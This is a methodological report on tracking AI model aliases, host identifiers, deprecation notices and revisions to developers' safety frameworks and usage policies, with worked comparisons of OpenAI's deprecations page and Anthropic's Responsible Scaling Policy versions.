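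On 9 July, one day before the test, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users. This probably didn't affect the result, because OpenAI presented Sol as a reasoning model while `chat-latest` still followed the Instant model, and the changelog has no entry for the alias until August.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests of a model that the company calls `gpt-5.5-instant`, a label missing from its August catalogue of API models. OpenAI published the card on 5 May and updated the model twice before the researcher tested it, so the card's safety scores apply to an earlier version.

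Changes to a documentation page can also suggest that a model has been updated. A copy of OpenAI's page for *chat-latest* from 20 June lists a maximum answer length of 16,384 tokens, and a copy from 7 July lists 128,000. The listed maximum conversation length rose from 128,000 tokens to 400,000. These changes could reflect the model update of 24 June, but OpenAI may just have corrected the page. A tracker should store such figures as evidence without treating them as proof of a new model.

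The completed rows for `chat-latest` look like this:

| Target | Start | End | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, snapshot not named | 5 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | Changelog, system card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant after its first update, snapshot not named | 28 May 2026 | 24 June 2026 | Changelog, release notes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant after its second update, snapshot not named | 24 June 2026 | 6 August 2026 | Changelog, outside log, documentation page |
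| Not named | 6 August 2026 | 7 October 2026 | Changelog |
| Not named | 7 October 2026 | Open on 13 November 2026 | Changelog |

The last two rows don't give a family because OpenAI changed its description of the alias. From 6 August the alias pointed to "the latest model available in ChatGPT for Plus and Pro users", two of the paid plans, though OpenAI's catalogue still used the old description on 24 August. In October the company added Business and Enterprise users. On 29 October OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro unchanged, according to the notice that Releasebot republished. Under the October description, that update should not have moved `chat-latest`, and the changelog has no entry for it.

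Earlier chat aliases had the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat* lists only `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` as a snapshot. When the company updated `chatgpt-4o-latest` in March 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes amounted to a single tweet.

The same test would be much easier to interpret if the researcher had used `gpt-5.6`. OpenAI announced on 9 July that this alias points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, and its documentation still listed that target on 3 September. The researcher would need only one row for the whole period, and others could directly call the identifier recorded there.

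The history of `deepseek-chat` shows that an alias can move often and still be traceable. It had ten documented releases in nineteen months. A paper that gives only "2025" as its test date could refer to several of them, but an exact date lets the reader find the version in DeepSeek's release notes. DeepSeek also published the weights of some versions, including V2.5, so researchers can run them again, which is impossible for the unnamed models behind `chat-latest`.

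### Why the host belongs in the key

The examples so far come from developers' own APIs. If a tracker also covers other hosts, its alias table needs a host column, and each lookup needs the host, identifier and date, because similar identifiers can point to very different models on different hosts. At OpenAI, `gpt-5` points to a snapshot from August 2025. The host Cortecs has offered the alias `gpt-5:latest`, which points to GPT-5.6 Sol.

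The reverse also happens, when one model has a different identifier at each host. Anthropic's documentation gives these forms for two versions of Claude Opus:

| Host | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | `claude-opus-4-6` |
| Amazon Bedrock | `anthropic.claude-opus-4-1-20250805-v1:0` | `anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1` |
| Google Cloud | `claude-opus-4-1@20250805` | `claude-opus-4-6` |

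A tracker should copy these identifiers from the documentation rather than build them from a pattern. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, Anthropic dropped the `-v1` ending with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a program that extended the pattern from Opus 4.6 would produce a name that doesn't exist. For some newer models, Bedrock customers must also add a prefix such as `global.` or `us.`, as in `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2`. The prefix is part of Amazon's system for serving a model across regions and does not indicate a different version.

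Smaller differences in punctuation can also break a search. GPT-5.6 Sol is `gpt-5.6-sol` at OpenAI, `gpt-5-6-sol` at Oxen.ai and `openai/gpt-5.6-sol` on Vercel's AI Gateway. The record for a gateway needs an additional field for the company that ran the model, because Vercel passes each request to an available provider and may not run the model itself.

Hosts also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall found a longer gap for `command-r-03-2024`, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere. Cohere retired it on 15 September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it until 19 August 2026, 338 days later. A model's "shut down" status therefore applies only to a particular host. In June 2026, a researcher could still have repeated a test of Claude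 3 Haiku through Amazon.

The repeated test may have used a different system, because hosts choose their own content filters and numerical precision. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI disclosed the precision of individual models. For the others, a tracker should enter "not disclosed" in the precision field, because readers could take an empty cell to mean that nobody had checked.

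A host may redirect an identifier to a newer model. According to Groq's release notes for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, requests to older identifiers automatically go to newer variants. A researcher could therefore keep using the same identifier and get answers from a different model, even though Meta had not changed the original weights. The alias table should record the redirect in a row under Groq and show no change under Meta.

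Replicate, another host, offers the most precise identifiers in the sample. It labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files change. Older versions remain available under their own hashes, so a researcher who recorded the hash can call the same version later and check that its files are identical to those in the original test. None of the other six hosts or the nine developers offered an equivalent.

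## Capturing pages so that a change can be proved

Replicate's customers can check a model's files against a hash, but developers' web pages have no equivalent. A company can rewrite a page, and the new text will look as if it had always been there. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a user said that the speech model `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20` had disappeared from OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns and asked whether the model would stay available. Another user then found it on the list, and the first replied that it had been missing earlier. Nobody had posted a copy of the page, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed and restored the entry or the user overlooked it.

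A capture can settle a dispute like this, but only if other people have reason to trust it. These steps produce captures that others can check:

1. Fetch the page. Log the full address, the time, the location of the computer that requested it and the status code that the server returned. Without these details, a tracker can confuse two versions of a page or mistake an error message for a new policy.
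2. Store the raw copy exactly as it arrived, ideally with a screenshot. This guards against mistakes in the later steps, because the tracker can go back and repeat them.
3. Extract the text that matters, leaving out menus, cookie banners and advertisements. Otherwise a new menu item will look like an edit.
4. Compute a hash of the raw copy and another of the extracted text. These reveal any later alteration of the stored files, accidental or deliberate.
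5. Compare the text with the last stored version. If the text hashes match, log the check and stop. If they differ, produce a line-by-line comparison. Software will catch a date that moves by one day, which a person rereading the page would probably miss.
6. Have a person review the differences. This guards against recording a software fault as a change of policy, and against losing an important edit among trivial ones.
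7. Ask an outside archive, such as the Internet Archive, to fetch the page as well. This protects the record if the tracker's own storage fails, and gives others a second copy if the company disputes the first.

Reviewers need to check changes carefully because a company's new name can obscure other edits. In October 2026, ConductAtlas logged that xAI had changed its name to "SpaceXSI" in its Terms of Service. The same revision required customers to resolve disputes in Texas courts. A line-by-line comparison would flag every line containing the company's name, and a hurried reviewer could miss the clause about courts.

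### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different one, and finding a second file with the same code is infeasible in practice.

Suppose a tracker captures a policy on 3 October and publishes the copy's SHA-256 hash that day. If the company disputes the text in December, anyone can hash the stored copy again and compare the results. A match shows that the copy has not changed since 3 October, but it doesn't show that the company's page ever contained those words, because someone could have added a false sentence to the file before hashing it.

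The hash must also be stored somewhere the tracker can't change it. Otherwise, the tracker could alter the copy and compute a new hash to match. The tracker can prevent this by publishing the hash or by having a timestamping service sign it together with the time.

Evidence of what a page contained has to come from a copy that someone other than the tracker fetched. An archive that fetches the page itself provides this evidence, but one that accepts an upload only preserves the tracker's copy.

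Comparing text hashes is a more reliable way to detect edits than comparing hashes of the raw copy. Many pages include a code that differs on every visit, so the raw hash can change each time even when the policy stays the same. The raw hash is still useful for showing whether the saved original has been altered.

### How Open Terms Archive does it

Open Terms Archive has automated most of this procedure. For each document, a contributor writes a short file, called a declaration, that gives the page's address and identifies the part containing the terms. According to Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*, the software fetches the page and saves a raw snapshot. It then extracts the terms and removes leftovers such as advertisements, along with details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links. If the remaining text differs from the last version, the software records a new version.

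Relative dates also need filtering, because they change even when nobody edits the page. For example, the independent list of OpenAI models at endoflife.date shows how long ago each model came out, as in "1 week ago".

The raw snapshots matter most when a declaration is wrong. If a company redesigns its site and the software starts to select only half of a policy, the new version will look as if the company deleted the other half. Maintainers can correct the declaration and extract the text again from the snapshots. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* also describes how to keep each old declaration with the date and time it last worked, so that the software applies the right one to each old snapshot.

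The archive stores its data with Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. Open Terms Archive's *How to create collection repositories* sets out separate repositories for declarations, snapshots and versions, with an optional fourth for the results of each tracking run. Git identifies each saved state by a hash that also depends on the state before it. Rewriting an old version therefore changes all the later identifiers, which anyone with an earlier copy can detect. According to *Creating a collection*, Open Terms Archive also gives maintainers of its own collections only limited rights over the snapshots and versions, because wider rights would let them corrupt the data.

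Open Terms Archive's current collection on generative AI in the EU has used this method since 11 November 2025. It runs twice a day, so readers can usually date a change to within about twelve hours, but it could still miss an entry that disappeared for three hours. People do some of the interpretation. The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen, which reuses the collection's data, publishes briefings on policy changes, including one on an update to Anthropic's privacy policy.

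### Three versions of one OpenAI notice

The same procedure works for technical documentation. OpenAI announces the retirement of API models by email and on a deprecations page, which also recommends a replacement for each model. A user quoted part of that page in the June 2026 forum thread *Clarification needed*. The quotation, an August copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a November copy give different replacements for the same models:

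| Model to be retired | June quotation | August copy | November copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | `gpt-5.5` | `gpt-5.6-sol` | `gpt-6.1-sol` |
| `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` | `gpt-5.4-mini` | `gpt-5.6-terra` | `gpt-6.1-terra` |
| `gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07` | `gpt-5.4-nano` | `gpt-5.6-luna` | `gpt-6-luna` |

The shutdown date is 11 December 2026 in all three, and the notice is dated 11 June in both copies. The August copy alone shows that OpenAI had edited the notice, because it mentions GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company did not announce until 26 June. The earlier recommendation comes from the forum quotation, which is accurate only if the user copied the table correctly.

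Other evidence narrows down when the edits happened. In mid-July, a user in the *Deprecation notice* thread complained that the page recommended `gpt-5.4-mini` as the replacement for a search model. The August copy recommends `gpt-5.6-terra` instead. If OpenAI updated all its recommendations together, the first edit to the GPT-5 notice came after the complaint. The second probably came after 29 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol.

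Customers benefit from current recommendations, and OpenAI has revised old notices in this way before. Its notice of 20 March 2023 recommends `gpt-4o`, whose first snapshot dates from May 2024. But someone with only the November copy could wrongly conclude that OpenAI told customers in June to move to a model it didn't release until late September.

### Shutdown dates that moved

OpenAI also changed some shutdown dates without changing the date of the notice. In an earlier version of the page, OpenAI gave 16 January 2026 for `codex-mini-latest`, a programming model. The August copy gives 12 February for that model and later dates for two other items:

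| Item | Earlier copy | August copy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| `codex-mini-latest` | 16 January 2026 | 12 February 2026 | 27 days |
| `gpt-4o-realtime-preview` | 24 March 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 44 days |
| Realtime API beta | 27 February 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 74 days |

A forum user noted that `codex-mini-latest` still worked on 20 January, which supports the later date. OpenAI announced the retirement on 17 November 2025, so its original date gave customers 60 days' notice, but someone who saw only the August copy would calculate 87 days.

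The earlier copy has a storage date in April 2026 but lacks a notice that OpenAI dated 24 March, so its text is probably older than the storage date. The server may have sent an outdated version from a cache. The copy shows that OpenAI once gave 16 January as the shutdown date, but not that the page still did so in April.

An accurate capture can still preserve a mistake on the page. The August copy lists `gpt-4-1106-preview` as shut down on 26 March 2026 and also as due to shut down on 23 October. One forum user reported that the model was already unavailable when OpenAI announced the October date, and later said that date applied to customised versions of the model, which is plausible but not stated on the page. The August copy also lists the speech model from the forum dispute as shut down on 23 July, but the November copy lists it as still available until 6 January 2027.

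The page even lists a model, `gpt-4o-audio`, that may never have existed under that name. priyata.kaneria reported in *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access* that the model returned an error despite an OpenAI email promising access until January 2027. Another user could not find the name in the API's model list and pointed out that the known versions all had "preview" in their names. The November copy of the page still lists `gpt-4o-audio`. In cases like these, the tracker needs to send a request to the model and store the response with the page.

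### The missing history

The August copy includes a long list of past deprecations, going back to 2022, that is missing from the November copy. The November copy comes from a different address, so the list may have moved, or one version of the page may omit it. The August copy is in Markdown, a plain-text format that OpenAI offers alongside its ordinary web pages. The format alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier copy appears to come from an ordinary web page and includes the history.

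OpenAI also rewrote the introduction. The August copy says that the page lists all API deprecations, but the November copy does not. Searches have not found the list elsewhere. OpenAI probably removed it during the rewrite, but the November capture could have missed a section that loads only when a reader clicks on it. Fetching both addresses on the same day and opening the page in a browser would help settle this. Until then, the record should describe the list as absent from the November copy, not as deleted.

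The loss also affects records of recent shutdowns. In August, OpenAI listed `gpt-4-0613`, `o1-2024-12-17` and several other models as due to shut down on 23 October. None of them appear in the November copy, so we can't use it to check whether they were shut down on time.

### OpenAI's notice periods

In August, OpenAI promised at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, such as its Codex programming models. Preview models could get much less notice, such as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns could shorten any of these periods. The earlier copy of the page lists no notice periods, so it does not show that these rules applied to retirements announced in 2025.

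By November, OpenAI had added image generation models to the three-month group. The November copy also lacks a promise to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance concerns require an earlier shutdown. On 10 November, OpenAI announced that it would retire `gpt-image-2` three months later, on 10 February 2027. That notice period fits the new wording, but a customer who had read the August copy could have expected six months' notice. The two copies do not show whether OpenAI changed the rule before or after announcing the retirement.

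OpenAI also gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum calls this a shutdown "without required notice". The November page doesn't give a reason for the shorter period. To assess such a complaint, a reader needs the rule as it stood on 14 October, but the August and November captures show only the rule before and after that date.

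The deprecations page isn't a complete record of when customers learned of a retirement. In the title of another thread, the poster complains that an email about retiring speech models isn't on the page, although the November copy lists those models with a notice date of 1 October. If the complaint was right, OpenAI added the entries after sending the email. Emails can also differ from the page. The one quoted in *Clarification needed* gives 10 December for the GPT-5 shutdown, while the page gives 11 December, so the tracker should store both the emails and the page.

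The changelog is no substitute because it omits some notices. OpenAI recorded the deprecations of 3 June and 26 August there, but a copy from 13 November has no entry for the GPT-5 notice of 11 June or for the notices of 1 and 14 October. The API's model list is a more useful second source because it can include a shutdown date for each model, according to OpenAI's *List models*. A tracker that already saves the list every day can therefore detect when a date changes, and a website redesign cannot create false differences between the saved lists.

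### Ways a capture can mislead

Layout changes can look like edits. The copies of OpenAI's changelog from 13 and 25 November come from different addresses, and the earlier one has an extra menu word, "Theme", and a garbled character in place of a multiplication sign, but neither difference affects the substance. Between August and November, OpenAI also redesigned its deprecations page, replacing separate notices in order of announcement with a single table of models in order of shutdown date. A line-by-line comparison would mark nearly everything as new, but comparing each model's dates and replacement finds the real changes.

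Regional versions of a page can create false changes too. Some addresses include a region code, such as the `en-US` in the link that the research group AIAL recorded for DeepSeek's terms. Other sites may choose the text based on the visitor's location without showing this in the address. Open Terms Archive ran its earlier AI collection from London, although it covered terms for the EU and China, so a site that selects terms by location could have sent it the British version. Trackers should fetch from the same place each time, and repeat the fetch from another country before recording a surprising result as a change.

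Some sites block automated visitors. The server may return an error, or it may return a success code with a page asking the visitor to prove they are human. A sudden drop in text length is a useful warning of a block. The tracker should log a blocked check as a failure, because "no change" would imply that it had seen the policy. ConductAtlas marks five of its 59 platforms as "Monitoring pending" and promises daily checks only where it can make them. If an important page blocks crawlers, a person can save a copy from an ordinary browser.

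Developers publish many system cards and safety frameworks as PDFs, and they can replace a file without changing its address. The page that links to the PDF then stays the same, so the tracker has to fetch and hash the file itself. A new hash doesn't prove that the wording changed, because re-exporting the same document can change the creation time stored inside it. Comparing the extracted text catches changes in wording, but a revised chart may show up only in images of the pages.

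The Internet Archive may have the only copy of a page from before a tracker started, and Open Terms Archive's software can import such copies. But the Internet Archive visits pages at irregular intervals, so matching copies from March and June do not rule out a temporary change in April. Some site owners also exclude the Internet Archive, and its copies can lack text that a page loads with a script.

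## Recording changes to safety frameworks and usage policies

A line-by-line comparison of two captures of a policy shows which words have changed, but not whether the company now promises more or less. The tracker therefore has to list each commitment with its old wording, its new wording and a judgement about how the change affects what the company promises.

A commitment is one thing that the company undertakes to do, or not to do, under stated conditions. If a sentence contains two promises, the tracker should enter them separately, because the company may later keep one and drop the other. For each old commitment, the person coding the change looks for the nearest counterpart in the new version, including its footnotes and appendices, and then applies one of five labels:

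- Added: the old version has no counterpart.
- Removed: the new version has no counterpart.
- Strengthened: the new text rules out something that the old text allowed.
- Weakened: the new text allows something that the old text ruled out.
- Reworded: the words differ, but the coder can find no difference in what they allow.

Replacing "we will" with "we may" weakens a promise by this test, because the company can now decline to act without breaking it.

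Each row should also show whether the developer announced the change and what reason it gave. The quotations should have their own field, separate from the label and the coder's reasoning, so that a reader who disagrees with the label can still use the row. Ideally, a second person labels the same rows without seeing the first person's labels. Where the two disagree, the text is often ambiguous, and the record should show that.

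The coder should work from the developer's own file. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, warns that its archived copy of the *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* may omit footnotes and tables, so a coder who relies on it could miss a change like the one Anthropic made to a footnote in May 2025. AGORA does set a good example by marking its summary and subject tags as awaiting a check by a second editor.

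### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A model that reached a threshold needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard. The ASL-3 standard required safeguards against misuse and against the theft of model weights by attackers without the resources of a state. If Anthropic could not meet this standard or put equivalent temporary measures in place, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

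Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this text on 24 February 2026. Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions on its update page, but not for this one. In the policy's changelog, it describes the revision only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate announcement. A tracker therefore has to make its own comparison, as the table below does for eight commitments.

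| Commitment | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if security falls short | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | No general counterpart | Removed | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
| Delay in two scenarios involving competitors | No counterpart | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Added | May help avoid a race to the bottom |
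| Security for models that greatly speed up AI research | "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard", against theft by states | "moonshot R&D for security" projects | Weakened | One company may be unable to meet the higher levels alone |
| Notice to the US government | "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | No counterpart | Removed | None given |
| Publishing information on reports of non-compliance | "We will also periodically release information" | "we may provide public notice" | Weakened | None given |
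| Telling the board about non-compliance | "regularly update the Board of Directors" | "quarterly updates to the Board" | Strengthened | None given |
| Regular reports on overall risk | No counterpart | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Added | An earlier report of this kind proved useful |
| Publishing a new version of the policy | "before any changes take effect" | "prior to or on its effective date" | Weakened | None given |

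The two rows on non-compliance show why commitments need to be split into separate rows. Anthropic now promises more reporting of non-compliance to its board but less to the public, and a single row on "reporting of non-compliance" would have hidden one of those changes.

The first two rows are separate because the new promise covers different situations, though a single row labelled "weakened" would also be reasonable. The new promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Even then, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger the new promise, and neither would a far more capable one if careless rivals were close behind.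 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, supports reading the older text as a commitment to pause, which it traces from the first version through 2.2.

The number of rows depends on choices like this one, so adding up the labels to score the whole revision would be misleading.

The comparison also shows changes that the announcement does not mention. In version 2.2, Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company promised to keep assessing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones, and cyberattacks have no entry. The record should list both changes as removals without a stated reason.

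### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the restructuring. First, its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favour competitiveness. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the strongest of its security levels as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined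 the policy's spirit.

Critics focused on the effect on other companies. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Gallagher regards the change as a predictable result of letting companies write their own rules, and quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky says the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account suggests that a costly pause can distort the tests meant to trigger it, as defenders of the change would argue, and that commercial pressure affects safety assessments, as the critics claim.

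On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a broader one on sabotage by AI systems. This sequence is consistent with both Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds and the suspicion that the company was about to cross one. A tracker should record both dates without attributing a motive.

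The label on the first row still applies, because Anthropic and its critics agree that the general pause is gone, even though they disagree about whether dropping it was wise. The exact quotation is still useful because summaries of the old promise vary. The Center for AI Safety describes it as a commitment "to never release catastrophically harmful AI". In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. That promise is broader than the summary because it includes training, and it is also conditional.

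The old promise also included a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. A fair record therefore shows that the default changed from pausing, with an exception for such competitors, to continuing, with exceptions for two favourable situations.

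### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next 134 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, has a changelog with reasons for each revision.

Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic might pause even where the policy did not require it. By version 3.4, the text said the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. "Reworded" is the right label for this change, because Anthropic had always been free to pause and the new sentence doesn't oblige it to, so none of the old commitment has been restored. Version 3.2 did strengthen the policy, by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

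Anthropic strengthened and later weakened its commitment to share safety reports with its staff. In version 2.2, it promised summaries to ordinary staff and fuller versions to a smaller group. In version 3.0, it promised the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 limits the complete reports to a group of at least 200 employees, while the others receive a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The commitment in version 3.4 is weaker than in 3.0 but arguably still stronger than in 2.2, so each "stronger" or "weaker" label needs to name the version used for comparison.

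The record should quote the developer's description of a change but label the change independently. Anthropic called its May 2025 revision "minor", but the label should be "weakened", with the extent unknown. The revision narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Previously the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people tricking a public model into helping them, rather than from a stolen copy. That may be right, but outsiders can't judge the size of the change because the policy doesn't give the number of employees with such access.

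Even Anthropic's own descriptions of a policy change can differ. Anthropic wrote on its update page that neither of the main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated AI research.

### When "weakened" is disputed

That threshold is a good test of the labels, because Anthropic replaced a number with a description. In version 2.2, it measured progress by effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth a further 3 times:

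4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years' progress in one, a factor of 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. Version 3.0 keeps the idea of two years' progress in one but drops the calculation.

Someone who wants outsiders to be able to check the policy will call this weaker, because a company can argue for longer about whether it has reached "two years of progress" than about whether it has reached a factor of 1,000. But the number was less certain than it looked, because Anthropic described the last of the three factors as an informal estimate. If that factor were actually 2, the threshold would fall from about 1,200 to about 550.

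By version 3.4, Anthropic had also changed the baseline. It now compares progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, rather than with the average for 2018 to 2024. If progress was faster after 2024, the threshold is now harder to reach. The new threshold also excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. But a model can now also meet the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost.

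The changes to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons are also mixed. Version 3.0 refers to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while version 3.4 also covers damage comparable to it, which makes the threshold broader. But the required level of help has risen from significantly helping an expert-backed team to substituting for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. It is impossible to tell from the text alone which change matters more.

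A separate field for precision helps when a revision removes a number and the direction of the change is unclear. The coder can enter "less precise", which is a fact about the text, and mark the direction as "disputed", with the arguments for each reading. The coder then uses "weakened" only for changes that allow something the old text ruled out.

SaferAI takes a stricter view of lost precision. Google DeepMind's framework used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score because the next version refers only to "historical rates". The lower score makes sense in a study of what outsiders can verify, but the study acknowledges that it scores whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed. A company could earn a good score with a precise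 threshold set far too high. The lower score therefore doesn't show that Google DeepMind would act later than before.

Other changes in the same revision are easier to label. Google DeepMind had written that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing, and now writes that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to find out who decides.

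SaferAI's reading of xAI's framework includes a less convincing example. It counts the change from "qualified" outside testers in February 2025 to "vetted and qualified" ones in August as one sign of increased discretion. Vetting lets xAI exclude testers, but it could also raise the standard of those it admits. In February xAI had also committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications, which is a clearer loss.

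### Commitments in a second document

A commitment that disappears from one document may have moved to another. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53, and it states in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy that it will deal with legal requirements through such documents. A tracker should also search the compliance framework before concluding that Anthropic no longer promises to notify the US government about more dangerous models.

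Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework need separate entries and histories, with a field for legal status. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and objects that the detailed promises are in the document without legal force. SaferAI also judged the voluntary policy to be more comprehensive, and scored version 2.2 for that reason. If both are right, the removal of the pause changed what Anthropic had told the public but not necessarily what it had told California. A tracker that merged the documents under "Anthropic's safety framework" could not show this difference.

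### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

Removals are harder to find when a changelog omits them. OpenAI replaced the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework with Version 2 in April 2025, and critics said that the revision dropped a provision without listing the removal in its changelog. To confirm this, a tracker needs the old text to show that the provision existed, the new text to show that it is gone, and the changelog to show that the removal was not listed.

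Published evidence supports a provisional label of "removed" for one provision, though this may not be the provision the critics had in mind. SaferAI quotes the Beta version as including a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk" and treats this as a commitment that OpenAI once made and no longer makes. It gave no company more than 10% for processes to find unknown kinds of risk.

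The passages of Version 2 that METR quotes describe how OpenAI models the threats in each category it already tracks, and they do not mention such a workstream. But someone would have to search the whole document, including for a weaker version in different words, to confirm that it is absent. SaferAI's account does not cover the changelog either. The row should therefore have "unconfirmed" in the field for whether OpenAI announced the change, and should describe the silent removal as an allegation until someone has checked.

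### Usage policies and their two dates

Anthropic announced a change to its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect 35 days later, on 12 November. Both dates belong in the row because a customer who did something on 1 November that only the new policy forbids was still within the rules, even if a capture from October already shows the new text.

Safety frameworks can change without advance notice. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy on the day it took effect, and the new version's wording on publication explicitly allows this.

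The labels also need adjusting for usage policies, which mostly bind customers. A new prohibition restricts customers further but doesn't oblige the company to do anything. "Strengthened" could mean either tighter limits on customers or a firmer promise from the company to enforce them, so each row should record whose obligations changed.

### Three ways of reading a framework

The Midas Project's Watchtower, METR and SaferAI all study safety frameworks, but they divide them up differently.

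| Project | What it records | How the loss of Anthropic's pause would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Individual changes and alleged violations | As a dropped core commitment |
| METR's *Common Elements* | Whether each of nine components is present | Perhaps not at all |
| SaferAI's scoring | A score for each company on each of 65 criteria | Probably as lower scores for some criteria |

Watchtower's entries are closest to the rows described here. Each one describes a particular event and explains why The Midas Project thinks it matters. A change is recorded only if someone notices it and considers it important, so Watchtower is good for finding significant events. It is unsuitable for measuring how often companies strengthen their policies, because a watchdog has less reason to write about improvements.

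METR looks for components that frameworks share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, and quotes the relevant passages from each company. In its December 2025 edition, all twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployed models, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The quotations make it easy to find the matching clause in another company's framework. But a table that records only whether each component is present is a poor way to detect weakening. Anthropic's version 3.0 still contains conditions for delaying development, so it could still be counted among the eight even though those conditions are much narrower than before.

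SaferAI scores degrees of commitment, so discretionary wording scores lower than a firm promise. Its weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company is scored on each criterion using a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

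Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their competitors have already written down. The gap between the median and the best combined score was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Within risk treatment, scores were lowest for the danger of losing control of an AI system, with a median of 6%.

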